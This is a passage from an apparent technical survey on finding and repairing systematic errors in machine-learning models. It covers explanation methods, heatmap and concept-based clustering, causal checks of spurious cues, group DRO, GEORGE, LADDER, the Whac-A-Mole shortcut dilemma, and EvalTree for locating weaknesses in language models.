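Heatmaps and grid cells can't be compared directly, so Zohdinasab and colleagues compared how the methods group the inputs. Each cell of a feature map is already a group. They grouped the heatmaps with a clustering algorithm that determines the number of clusters automatically, applying it to the full heatmaps and to two versions compressed to two dimensions. In total they compared 13 configurations: two heatmap methods in three versions each, and seven feature maps, one for each combination of attributes.

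To compare grouping *B* with grouping *A*, take a group *D* from *B* and let *p* be the share of its members that belong to group *i* of *A*. The squares of these shares add up to 1 if all members of *D* are also together in *A*, and to much less if they are scattered. The similarity is the average of this sum over all groups in *B*:

$$GS(B,A)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{D\in B}\sum_i p_{D,i}^2.$$

The result depends on which grouping comes first, so the researchers report the higher of the two values. If 77 of a cell's 100 digits are in one heatmap cluster and 23 are in another, the cell's score is 0.77² + 0.23², or about 0.65.

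That is also the average similarity between feature maps and integrated gradients. For LIME, the average was 0.64. Individual scores varied widely:

| Attributes in the map | Heatmaps | Digits: integrated gradients | Digits: LIME | Reviews: integrated gradients | Reviews: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Full | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| All three | Compressed | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
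| Slant (digits) or verbs (reviews) | Full | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Brightness and gaps (digits) or positive and negative words (reviews) | Compressed | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Zohdinasab and colleagues consider the averages relatively low and conclude that the two kinds of explanation divide the inputs differently. But their measure does not correct for chance. If 90% of the fives had a similar slant and fell into one cell, even random groups of digits would score above 0.8 against that map, which may explain the high scores for slant. Small groups also look purer by chance, and the full heatmaps produced more and smaller clusters than the compressed ones. The study also does not compare LIME's clusters with those of integrated gradients, so it is unclear whether two heatmap methods would agree better with each other.

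The study also included a survey of software-engineering researchers, who judged which explanations gave a plausible reason for a mistake. Each questionnaire showed ten misclassified inputs with all three explanations, and respondents could choose several or none. Across the 48 questionnaires (29 on digits and 19 on reviews), respondents chose no explanation in 133 of 480 answers (28%).

| Share of answers that chose it | Digits | Reviews |
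|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 30% | 66% |
| Feature map | 24% | 39% |
| LIME | 22% | 32% |
| None | 37% | 13% |

For one image of a 5, 23 of the 29 respondents chose integrated gradients, which highlighted the pixels that made the top of the 5 look like the closed loop of a 9. For one review, 14 of 19 chose integrated gradients, which marked the word "stupid", and 11 chose the feature map, which showed more negative than positive words. On digits, respondents often found only one kind of explanation convincing. They chose the feature map alone 36 times, integrated gradients alone 58 times and the two together 24 times.

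These answers measure how plausible the explanations seemed. The respondents did not know why the classifiers had failed, so they may have chosen convincing but wrong explanations, much as people in the study by Johnson and colleagues wrote false descriptions of coherent slices. The respondents also saw the attribute values of only one input at a time, without the error rate of similar inputs. The questionnaires therefore provide little evidence of how well a feature map describes a group of failures.

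### The same features for good and bad forecasts

Tabular data shows what LIME can reveal about errors when the features already have names, such as "advertising costs". In *Why Does My Model Fail?*, Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2020) studied a model that predicts the monthly sales of stores belonging to Ahold Delhaize, a Dutch retailer. About 4% of its predictions had large errors, which they defined as errors more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the third quartile.

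They ran LIME on every prediction in the test set, kept the five most important features for each, and counted how often each feature appeared:

| Feature | Large errors | Other predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising costs | 18.8% | 18.7% |
| Contract hours | 17.5% | 17.9% |
| Number of transactions | 15.1% | 15.6% |
| Floor surface | 12.4% | 12.2% |
| Number of staff | 12.3% | 13.4% |
| Month | 10.9% | 9.4% |

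Lucic and colleagues describe the figures as shares of predictions. With five features per prediction, such shares should add up to about 500%, but the published columns add up to 95%. The figures are probably shares of all top-five places, in which case advertising costs were among the top five for about 94% of predictions in both groups.

A list of important features would not help an analyst recognise a bad forecast, because whether a forecast is wrong depends partly on the actual sales, which LIME never receives. The comparison is limited because it covers only which features appeared, not their weights or values. For example, two forecasts could both depend on advertising costs while one store spent a normal amount and the other spent far more than any store in the training data.

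Their own method looks for such unusual values. It takes LIME's top five features and repeatedly replaces each value with one drawn from the range typical of acceptable forecasts. It keeps the replacements that bring the forecast close enough to the actual sales, and reports their average plus or minus one standard deviation as a "reasonable range". For example, one store with a large error had spent 18,161 on advertising, while the reasonable range was 8,290 to 15,322.

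All five features lay outside their ranges for 48% of the large errors, but also for 24% of the other predictions. Because large errors are rare, a rule that flagged predictions on this basis would mostly raise false alarms. Among 10,000 predictions, it would flag 192 of the 400 with large errors and 2,304 of the other 9,600, so only about 8% of the flagged predictions would have a large error.

In a study with 75 participants, people who saw these ranges agreed more strongly that they understood why the model made large errors. The control group saw no explanations, so the study does not show that the ranges work better than LIME. Lucic and colleagues had planned to give that group LIME explanations, but test users who were given them could not make sense of questions about errors.

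### Suspected and unsuspected signals

Heatmaps have been better at revealing that a model relies on a misleading signal. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, created such a signal by pasting every bird in a set of photographs onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A network trained on these pictures distinguished the two backgrounds with 97% accuracy when they contained no animals, which showed that it had learned the backgrounds.

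They then tested 15 attribution methods, including LIME, by comparing their heatmaps with an ideal one that attributes the prediction entirely to the background. They measured the match by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. LIME scored 0.59 and integrated gradients 0.70. Most other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.7, but two variants of a gradient method scored below 0.1.

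All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a second, more lenient standard, which weights the ideal heatmap by the scores that the same method gives to the background without an animal. The stricter comparison is better evidence because the lenient one partly tests whether a method's scores are consistent with each other.

Heatmaps were much less useful for detecting wrong labels, another common cause of error slices. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared the heatmaps of mislabelled pictures with those from a network trained on the correct labels. The two sets looked alike for every method, with similarity scores from 0.73 to 0.99.

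Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw pictures, predictions and heatmaps, then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). With two of the three heatmap methods, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With the third, integrated gradients, it was 3 for both models. Most testers noticed that the flawed model's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it.

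The researchers in these experiments knew what to look for, but developers often don't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined that situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In each dataset, they added a signal to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the signal if adding it to images of other classes changed more than 85% of the predictions to that class, and as sound if it changed at most 10%.

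They tested four attribution methods, though not LIME. For integrated gradients, the similarity to an ideal heatmap that highlights only the signal was:

| Model and images | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model relies on the tag, images with a tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Sound model, images with a tag | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Model relies on the blur, images with a blurred background | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

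The method detected the tag fairly well but missed the blur, even though the researchers knew where the blur was. On dog photographs with a tag, the heatmaps of a model that ignored the tag looked almost as suspicious as those of a model that relied on it (middle row). A developer could waste time removing a shortcut that the model does not use.

To imitate a developer who does not know about the signal, the researchers made heatmaps only for images without it. They compared the flawed model's heatmaps with those of a sound model, reasoning that similar heatmaps would give no warning. On hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for a method called guided backpropagation and 0.35, which counts as weak, for integrated gradients. The heatmaps therefore differed for some methods, but a developer with only the flawed model would have no sound model to compare it with and would have to notice something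 odd in the heatmaps unaided.

A user study with 200 participants tests this more directly. Participants again rated models from 1 to 5, and the researchers warned one group about possible misleading signals. The study included SmoothGrad, which produces heatmaps, a method that lists the training images with the most influence on a prediction, and TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept, such as a tag on an X-ray. For TCAV, the user supplies example images of the concept, and a linear classifier finds the direction in the model's activations that separates them from other images. TCAV then checks whether moving an image's activations in that direction raises the class score.

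| Median rating | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, participants who saw an explanation gave the flawed model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for those who saw only its predictions. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it. TCAV describes the signal as a named attribute, but someone has to suspect that attribute first. When the researchers tested only other concepts, the results for flawed and sound models did not differ significantly.

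Neither study tested slice discovery, so they do not show that it would have exposed the unsuspected signals. In principle it has an advantage, since a developer can cluster errors without first suspecting a particular signal. If the clusters suggest that tags matter, the developer can then check that signal with TCAV or a heatmap.

### Shortcuts that have not caused errors

A heatmap can reveal a problem that slice discovery misses. Suppose a model recognises the X-rays of young children by a hospital tag, and in the test set all young children have the tag and nobody else does. The model makes no mistakes on this set, so there are no errors to cluster. A heatmap of one correctly classified child's X-ray could still highlight the tag. Without the heatmap, the problem would surface only when the model was used at a hospital with different tags.

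This has happened with real shortcuts. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case. A classifier seemed to recognise horses well, but its heatmaps for some horse photographs concentrated on a photographer's tag in the corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

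They found the tag with *spectral relevance analysis*, which spares a person from looking through every heatmap. It calculates a heatmap for each image of a class, shrinks all the heatmaps to the same size and clusters them. A cluster whose heatmaps concentrate on one corner stands out, even if the model classified every image in it correctly. A person then looks at the images to see what is in that corner.

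In their 2022 paper, Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that explanations exposed a shortcut in this case and several others, including a wolf classifier that LIME showed was relying on snow, and detectors of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They add that researchers had often known or suspected the signal beforehand. For visible signals, they advise developers to explain the model's score for the class associated with the suspected signal, using images that contain it. In the example above, a heatmap of an adult's X-ray without a tag would probably show nothing unusual.

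### Clustering by heatmap or by appearance

HUDD applies the clustering of heatmaps to errors. It was designed for safety engineers who need to know in which situations a network fails, for example when a camera monitors a driver. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2024), whose team developed HUDD, describe the procedure in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*:

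1. Collect the images on which the network fails.
2. For each image, pass the network's output backwards from layer to layer, dividing it among the neurons according to their contribution. This gives one heatmap per layer.
3. For each layer, measure the distance between every pair of heatmaps and merge the most similar images into clusters.
4. Keep the layer with the most compact clusters.
5. Show an engineer a few images from each cluster.

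HUDD can use more than the raw input because its heatmaps of inner layers score neurons instead of pixels. An engineer still has to name what the images in each cluster share, such as a closed eye in a system that detects where a driver is looking.

The same team developed SAFE, which groups the images by appearance without using the failing network. It extracts features from each image with a network trained on ordinary photographs, reduces the number of dimensions and looks for dense regions. This is close to clustering in an outside embedding, except that SAFE uses only the failures.

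Attaoui and colleagues compared 99 variants of the two methods on six networks for car tasks such as detecting drowsiness and predicting steering angles. They caused failures by altering images that the networks had processed correctly, for instance by adding blur, noise, darkness or a face mask. They then measured each cluster's purity, the share of its images with the most common alteration. Median purity was 80% for variants that used networks trained on general photographs, without further training. It was 65% for a group that included the heatmap variants and *autoencoders*, networks that learn to compress and rebuild images. The best variant clustered images by appearance and averaged 94.9% purity.

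They suggest that heatmaps did worse because a heatmap cannot represent a change that affects every pixel. The network may fail on two images because of blur, but if one has a shadow over the mouth and the other over the eyes, different pixels may drive its output and the images end up in different clusters. This matches the 2022 result for blurred backgrounds and is similar to the case of the sepia photographs, which LIME cannot explain with patches.

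However, the choice of failures favoured clustering by appearance. In four of the six networks, every planted failure came from noise, blur, darkness or a change of scale, all of which affect the whole image. Heatmaps might do better on a test with more local causes, such as hospital tags. The 65% figure also covers both heatmaps and autoencoders, so it is only a rough guide to how HUDD itself performs.

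Networks trained on general photographs did worse after Attaoui and colleagues trained them further on images without the planted failures. Median purity fell to 40% with clustering algorithms that look for dense regions and to 27% with k-means. The researchers think the networks lost features that would have separated the failures.

HUDD and SAFE use only the failures, so an engineer who finds a cluster of faces with sunglasses still has to measure how often the model fails on such faces in general.

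### Explanations for cohorts

Another compromise is to give one feature attribution for a whole group of inputs, called a *cohort*. *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a disease from a patient's age and family history. Age matters more on average across all patients. But both features matter for young patients with many affected relatives, and neither matters for older patients, because a small change in either would not alter their prediction.

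The obvious procedure is to run LIME or SHAP on every patient and average the scores within each group. The trouble is that these methods also use inputs from outside the group, so the model's behaviour on older patients can affect the explanation for younger ones. CohEx recalculates the attributions after each change to the cohorts, using only the current members. It looks for cohorts *X₁*, …, *Xₖ* that minimise

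$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{x\in X_j}\bigl\lVert \omega(X_j,x)-e_j\bigr\rVert^2,$$

plus a penalty for having too many cohorts. Here ω(*Xⱼ*, *x*) is the attribution for input *x* calculated within its cohort, and *eⱼ* is the cohort's average attribution. The members of a cohort must also lie close together in the input space, so that a person can describe them.

Meng and colleagues tested CohEx on the patient example, on hourly bicycle rentals and on handwritten digits. In the patient example, only CohEx, of the six methods they compared, found a group for whom family history mattered more than age. Its explanations for a fixed cohort also changed less than the other methods' did when they added a random input.

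CohEx's cohorts were unstable. The researchers ran CohEx repeatedly on the same data and measured how well the resulting cohorts agreed, with 100% meaning perfect agreement and 0% meaning agreement no better than chance. CohEx scored 41% on patients, 44% on bicycle rentals and 33% on digits. A competing method based on a decision tree scored 47%, 100% and 100%. A developer who runs CohEx twice may therefore get quite different cohorts, so it is risky to treat any one of them as a real category.

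CohEx also groups inputs by what the model relies on, and never uses the true labels. A cohort in which age drives the predictions may contain no errors. If the model relies on age for both correct and incorrect predictions, as the sales model relied on advertising costs, the cohorts will not separate the two. A developer can calculate each cohort's error rate afterwards, but CohEx does not search for cohorts with high error rates.

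### One mistake in terms of concepts

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou proposed conceptual counterfactual explanations in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes Using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022). Like TCAV, their method uses example images to find a direction in the model's activations for each concept. Given a mistake, it then looks for a small combination of concepts that would correct the prediction. If *z* is the image's late-layer vector, *g* the rest of the network, *y* the true label and *cᵢ* the direction of concept *i*, the method in outline chooses weights *wᵢ* that minimise

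$$L\Bigl(y,\;g\bigl(z+\textstyle\sum_i w_i c_i\bigr)\Bigr)+\alpha\sum_i|w_i|+\beta\sum_i w_i^2.$$

The first term is the loss after the change, and the other two keep the change small and limited to a few concepts. A large positive weight means adding the concept would help correct the mistake, and a large negative weight means removing it would.

Suppose the X-ray model gives an untreated patient a 20% probability of pneumothorax. This is −1.39 on the log-odds scale, where 0 is a probability of 50%. If one unit of "chest drain" adds 4 to the log-odds, 0.35 units are enough to reach 50%. If one unit of "sharp image" adds only 0.5, 2.8 units are needed. Because of the penalties, the method therefore chooses the drain, and the explanation is that the model would have found the collapsed lung if the patient had a drain. Unlike LIME, the method can add something that is missing from the picture,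 and unlike CB-SLICE, it works on ordinary networks.

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou trained models on data with a planted correlation and report that their method could identify the planted attribute from a single mistake. As with attribute search, someone has to include the right concept in the list. The method also changes activations instead of images, and the changed activations may not correspond to any possible X-ray.

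A change can also correct a prediction without addressing the cause of the mistake. Suppose the model misses a collapsed lung in another untreated patient because the X-ray is badly blurred. Adding a drain to the image might still raise the score enough to correct the answer, since this model responds strongly to drains. The explanation would then be the same for both patients, although blur caused the second mistake. To separate the two causes, a developer has to return to groups and compare the miss rates of sharp and blurred X-rays, with and without drains.

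## From an error slice to its cause and a repair

Splitting a group by two attributes can separate their effects, but only if someone has recorded both. Suppose that a hospital took some of the 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs in the constructed example on an older scanner, and that it used this scanner mostly for patients without drains. The model misses 45% of the patients without a drain and 5% of the others. The missing drain could explain that gap, and so could the scanner:

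| Group | X-rays | Missed, if the drain matters | Missed, if the scanner matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drain, older scanner | 160 | 72 (45%) | 89 (56%) |
| No drain, newer scanner | 40 | 18 (45%) | 1 (2.5%) |
| Drain, older scanner | 40 | 2 (5%) | 22 (55%) |
| Drain, newer scanner | 760 | 38 (5%) | 18 (2.4%) |

Both columns add up to 90 misses without a drain and 40 with one, so a developer who looks only at drains cannot tell the two models apart. The repairs would differ, since one model needs more X-rays of untreated patients and the other needs more from the older scanner. Looking only at scanners is no better, because even if the drain is what matters, the model misses 37% of the older scanner's X-rays and 7% of the newer one's.

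The answer depends on the two middle rows, which have only 40 X-rays each. If the hospital had used the older scanner for every untreated patient and nobody else, those rows would be empty and comparing groups could not answer the question. The table also cannot rule out a third attribute that nobody recorded, such as how ill the patients were.

Researchers have tested several possible causes of the gap between men and women in chest X-ray diagnosis. One is that breast shadows hide signs of disease. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) reports that cropping the breasts out of the images did not reduce the gaps, and that the gaps varied more between datasets than a biological cause would predict.

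*Slicing Through Bias*, which traced much of the pneumothorax gap to chest drains, identifies ECG cables as a possible new cause of errors for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Among healthy patients, cables appeared in 95% of the labelled X-rays in the worst slice and 10% in the best. Among patients with atelectasis, they appeared in 50% in the worst slice and 99% in the best. A model that treats cables as a sign of atelectasis would produce this pattern. But patients on heart monitors may differ from others in many ways, so these figures alone do not prove that the model uses the cables.

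### Changing one attribute at a time

A more direct test is to change the attribute and leave everything else alone. CB-SLICE and conceptual counterfactual explanations do this inside the model. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, do it with pictures:

1. Generate many images of a class from a plain prompt and measure the classifier's error rate.
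2. Have a captioning model describe the images the classifier got wrong.
3. Generate new images from these captions and measure the error rate again.
4. Try each sentence of a caption separately, then drop adjectives, to find a short description that still raises the error rate.

They applied this to a standard ImageNet classifier:

| Prompt | Any serious error | One particular error |
|---|---|---|
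| A fly | 0.48% | 0.0014% (bee) |
| A fly on a flower | 4.11% | 0.72% (bee) |
| A crayfish | 0.93% | 0.00047% (chain-link fence) |
| A crayfish in a net | 6.31% | 1.73% (chain-link fence) |

Errors this rare would hardly show up in an ordinary test set. The researchers generated 4.3 million images of crayfish to measure the rate in the third row. The effect also appeared with another image generator, DALL·E 2. The classifier called none of its 30 flies bees, but it called nine of its 30 flies on flowers bees. In the same comparison on real photographs from a web search, errors rose from zero to two of 30 for flies mistaken for bees and from zero to four of 30 for crayfish mistaken for fences, though differences that small could be due to chance.

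These pictures are not matched pairs, because each prompt produces a new insect in a new pose. Hoverflies visit flowers and look like bees, so adding a flower to the prompt may also change the fly. The generator can also misrepresent how common a trait is. About 9% of the crayfish it produced were blue, although only about one real crayfish in 10,000 is. The search can also miss a stronger cause. For Persian cats mistaken for snow leopards, it selected a green background, but Wiles and colleagues found that snow raised the error rate five times as high.

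Matched pairs are easy to make if a dataset's images are built from layers. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built such a dataset, UrbanCars, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022) by pasting a car and a second object, such as a stop sign or a cow, onto a background. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes pairs from this dataset that differ only in the background.

Ordinary photographs and X-rays have no layers, so a generative model has to edit them. *RadEdit* (2023) applies such editing to biomedical images. An edit can change too much. For example, a model trained on hospital archives might add a chest drain and also re-expand the collapsed lung, because treated lungs often look that way.

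An edit can also change too little. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) used a generative editor to replace backgrounds and a vision-language model to check the results. The edits damaged the main object in at most 0.3% of cases, but only 14% to 43% of those that passed the check changed the background from one type to the other. If the model's answer stays the same after an edit that didn't change the background type, the attribute may still matter.

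Large edits can shift a model's score regardless of what they show, so the test needs a placebo. To find out whether water affects the score, Alavi replaces land with water and compares the effect with that of replacing land with different land. An earlier version of the test, which used flips, crops and colour changes for comparison, wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, while the version that used placebos confirmed none.

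Measuring the change in the model's score is also better than counting changed answers. When Alavi trained networks on images with eight misleading cues, changing one cue rarely changed the answer because the other seven still supported it. A test based on changed answers found none of the cues in three of five runs, while a test based on scores found all eight.

### Training images and heatmaps

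Edits can show that a model uses a cue, and the training data may show why it learned to use it. Influence functions, which InfEmbed uses to group errors, estimate which training images affected a particular mistake. Sometimes a person can find the reason by looking through the training images for one class.

Li and colleagues describe such a case in ImageNet. A standard network recognised 48% of cartons, compared with 76% of all images. Many of the training photographs of cartons had a Chinese watermark across the middle, probably because they came from carton factories' websites, but none of the validation photographs did. When the researchers overlaid a similar watermark on all the validation images, accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and one of the new errors was a goldfish labelled "carton".

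Heatmaps of the training images that contained the watermark showed that the network focused on it. They can also help with the drain slice. Once a developer knows that the model does worse on patients without drains, a heatmap of a *treated* patient's X-ray can show whether the score depends on the tube itself or on something nearby, such as a monitor cable. This narrows down what to edit, but the developer still has to make the edit to confirm the cause.

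### Retraining for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group does worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\bigl(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\bigr),$$

where *n_g* is the number of training examples in group *g*. The method normally needs group labels. GEORGE uses its clusters instead, and *No Subclass Left Behind* compares the results with training on the true groups. The figures are for the worst group:

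| | Ordinary training | GEORGE | True group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA hair colour (accuracy) | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
| Handwritten digits (accuracy) | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| Skin lesions that needed a biopsy (AUC) | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.875 |

On Waterbirds, GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2%. Across the four datasets, it reduced the worst group's error rate by an average of 22%, while using the true labels reduced it by an average of 51%.

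The large shortfall on CelebA came from poor clusters. With clusters of BiT embeddings, the share of blond men in the best-matching cluster rose from 14% to 93%, and worst-group accuracy after retraining reached 87.3%, but overall accuracy fell from 95.7% to 91.5%. On the other datasets, GEORGE's usual clusters worked better than the BiT clusters.

Even the true labels did not help on the skin lesions. *No Subclass Left Behind* distinguishes groups that are rare from groups that are inherently hard because they resemble another class. Giving a group more weight can fix errors caused by rarity, but not errors caused by resemblance. Lesions that doctors could diagnose only with a biopsy may be hard to judge from a photograph.

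A developer without labels may also overestimate the repaired model. On CelebA, GEORGE's retrained model scored 70.8% on its worst cluster but 53.7% on the true worst group.

### LADDER

Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, have a language model propose the attributes. For each class, their method works as follows:

1. Translate the classifier's activations into the embedding space of a vision-language model.
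2. Subtract the average of the misclassified images from the average of the correct ones. The result points towards what the misclassified images lack.
3. Retrieve the 100 or 200 sentences closest to this direction from a collection of captions or radiology reports.
4. Ask a language model (GPT-4o) which attributes the sentences suggest.
5. Measure the error rate on images that do not match each attribute, and keep the attribute if the rate is at least 10 points above that of the class.

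For pneumothorax, the retrieved sentences included mentions of chest tubes, which radiologists had written down but the image labels left out. LADDER can also use information recorded with an image. On mammograms, it found a 10-point gap between two ways of encoding brightness, a difference that would not appear in a caption.

To repair the classifier, LADDER labels a held-out set of images by each attribute, balances the set and retrains only the last layer. This gives one last layer per attribute. For a new image, LADDER uses the layer whose attribute matches the image best. The worst-group accuracies were:

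| | Ordinary training | Group DRO with true labels | LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 87.1% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 62.2% | 88.1% | 88.9% |
| Pneumothorax without chest tubes | 60.3% | 71.1% | 76.2% |
| Mammograms (RSNA), cancer without calcifications | 69.8% | 72.3% | 76.4% |
| Mammograms (VinDr), abnormality without calcifications | 45.6% | 67.1% | 82.5% |

Surprisingly, inferred attributes beat true labels. Part of the reason may be that LADDER corrects for several attributes and switches between last layers, so the comparison does not isolate the quality of its labels. The pneumothorax baseline is also uncertain, because Ghosh and colleagues elsewhere report 31% accuracy for patients without tubes. LADDER's figures are not comparable with GEORGE's, because ordinary training reached 62.2% on CelebA in one study and 40.3% in the other.

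LADDER's fifth step measures an association, so confounded attributes can pass it. LADDER's attributes for pneumothorax included air trapped in pockets, which may affect the model's predictions or may just be common in patients with drains. Ghosh and colleagues rely on experts, such as clinicians, to check the attributes before the repair.

Retraining the last layer also works only if the earlier layers already represent what the model should use. In Alavi's experiments, it raised worst-group accuracy to 95.7% on a network pretrained on ImageNet, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. On a network trained from scratch with four strong shortcuts, worst-group accuracy reached 19.0%, compared with 71.3% from retraining the whole network.

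### Collecting or generating more data

The most obvious repair is to collect more images from the slice, as Cabrera and colleagues did for their eyeglass detector. When such images are rare or expensive, a developer can generate them. Alavi replaces the suspected cue at random in the training images, so that it no longer predicts the label. Exact edits use the layers from which the images were built:

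| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Generated edits | Exact edits | Group DRO with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 80.0% | 93.5% | 86.3% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 72.0% | 94.1% | 80.5% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | 42.8% | not available | 87.6% |

The exact edits did better than training with true group labels, but the generated edits did worse. The attributes came from the model's own mistakes in both versions, so the difference is mainly due to the quality of the edits.

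Bad edits can also lower a model's accuracy. In a variant of Waterbirds with misleading backgrounds and a misleading watermark, Alavi deliberately pasted the wrong type of bird into 5% of the edited images and kept the old label. With edits that changed only the backgrounds, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

### When one repair strengthens another shortcut

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to test what happens when a model has two shortcuts. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training data, the background and the second object each match the type of car 95% of the time. The researchers then applied group DRO with labels for one cue or both. These accuracies follow from the gaps they report:

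| Training | Only the background is unusual | Only the object is unusual | Both are unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, background labels | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, object labels | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO, both labels | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

Reducing the model's reliance on one shortcut made it rely more on the other. Li and colleagues call this a Whac-A-Mole dilemma.

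A method called EIIL infers the groups from a partly trained model, but it did not avoid the problem. After one pass through the data, the model relied mainly on backgrounds, so EIIL repaired that shortcut and accuracy on unusual objects fell to 70.8%. After two passes, the model had learned to use the objects, and accuracy on unusual backgrounds fell to 74.0% instead.

Alavi explains the effect with a simple model in which cues vote. Suppose the car itself contributes 1 to the score for the right answer, and the background and the object each add 2 if they match the car and subtract 2 if they do not. The answer is right if the total is above zero:

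| Group | Before the repair | After removing the background's vote |
|---|---|---|
| Both match | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Only the background is unusual | 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Only the object is unusual | 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Both are unusual | 1 − 2 − 2 = −3 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

The group with an unusual object goes from right to wrong because the background no longer adds to its total. The object's weight did not change in this example, so a group can get worse even if the model does not rely more on the other shortcut. The worst total still rises, from −3 to −1, and Alavi proves that a repair never lowers worst-group accuracy in this kind of linear model. Li and colleagues' results fit this, since accuracy on cars with two unusual cues rose in every row.

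Real networks follow the rule only roughly. In Alavi's experiment with four shortcuts, 97.6% of the significant changes went in the predicted direction, but some groups that should have stayed the same lost 8.5 points on average. *MiMu* (2025) reports that performance with both a strong and a weak shortcut can fall between the levels each produces alone, and calls the interaction an open question.

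A developer who knows all the shortcuts can repair them together. Li and colleagues train a separate last layer for each type of altered image, plus a classifier that sets each layer's weight. On UrbanCars, this raised accuracy to between 90% and 95% in all three unusual groups. The method needs no labels for individual images, but someone has to name the types of shortcut first. Ghosh and colleagues report that LADDER does better on UrbanCars without this step.

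Tests of a repair usually cover only the shortcuts it was meant to remove. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that such tests cannot show whether the model now uses meaningful features or another shortcut. Developers therefore need to search for error slices again after each repair. In one of Alavi's runs on photographs of birds, the search found the watermark only in the second round, after the model had stopped relying on the background.

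## Language models, object detectors and image generators

Most of the methods so far look for the failures of image classifiers. Each test image has one correct label, so the model is either right or wrong, and the developer can search only the images in the test set. A chatbot's answer to an open question, by contrast, has no correct label, so a person or another model has to judge it. An object detector can find three cars in a photograph, miss two more and mistake a dumpster for a truck. An image generator works from a written prompt, so a developer can write new test inputs as needed.

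### Sorting questions by the skill they require

The words of a test question rarely name the skill it requires. A developer can infer such attributes from an embedding of the text, from labels that another language model assigns, or from the activations of the model under investigation. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, combine labels with embeddings:

1. A language model (GPT-4o mini) reads each question with its solution and describes the skill it requires, such as "analyzing geometric relationships using trigonometric principles".
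2. An embedding model turns each description into a vector.
3. K-means divides the vectors into two to ten clusters, then divides each cluster again, which produces a tree with single questions at its tips.
4. The language model summarises the descriptions under each branch in one phrase.

The vectors come from the descriptions, so a question about trains and one about bank interest can share a branch if both need the same algebra. The model's errors don't affect how the tree is built, so a branch also includes questions the model got right. This avoids the mistake of describing a cluster that contains only failures.

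EvalTree then looks for branches where accuracy is significantly below a user-set threshold. With a threshold of 50% and a 5% significance level, a branch of 20 questions passes this test if the model answered at most five correctly, and a branch of 100 passes if it answered at most 41. For EvalTree to return a branch, every sub-branch directly below it with at least 20 questions must pass too. If a model does badly on algebra but well on basic arithmetic within it, EvalTree moves down the tree and may return only "abstract algebra". Zeng and colleagues do not correct for the number of branches tested, so some may pass by chance.

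On MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of problems about combinations and arrangements but 49.1% of those about trigonometric geometry. Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two simpler methods. One prompts a language model to list 20 weaknesses from 50 failures and 50 successes, and the other sorts all questions into a flat list of 20 skills. On held-out questions, the evaluated models did worse on the weaknesses identified by EvalTree than on those identified by the other methods.

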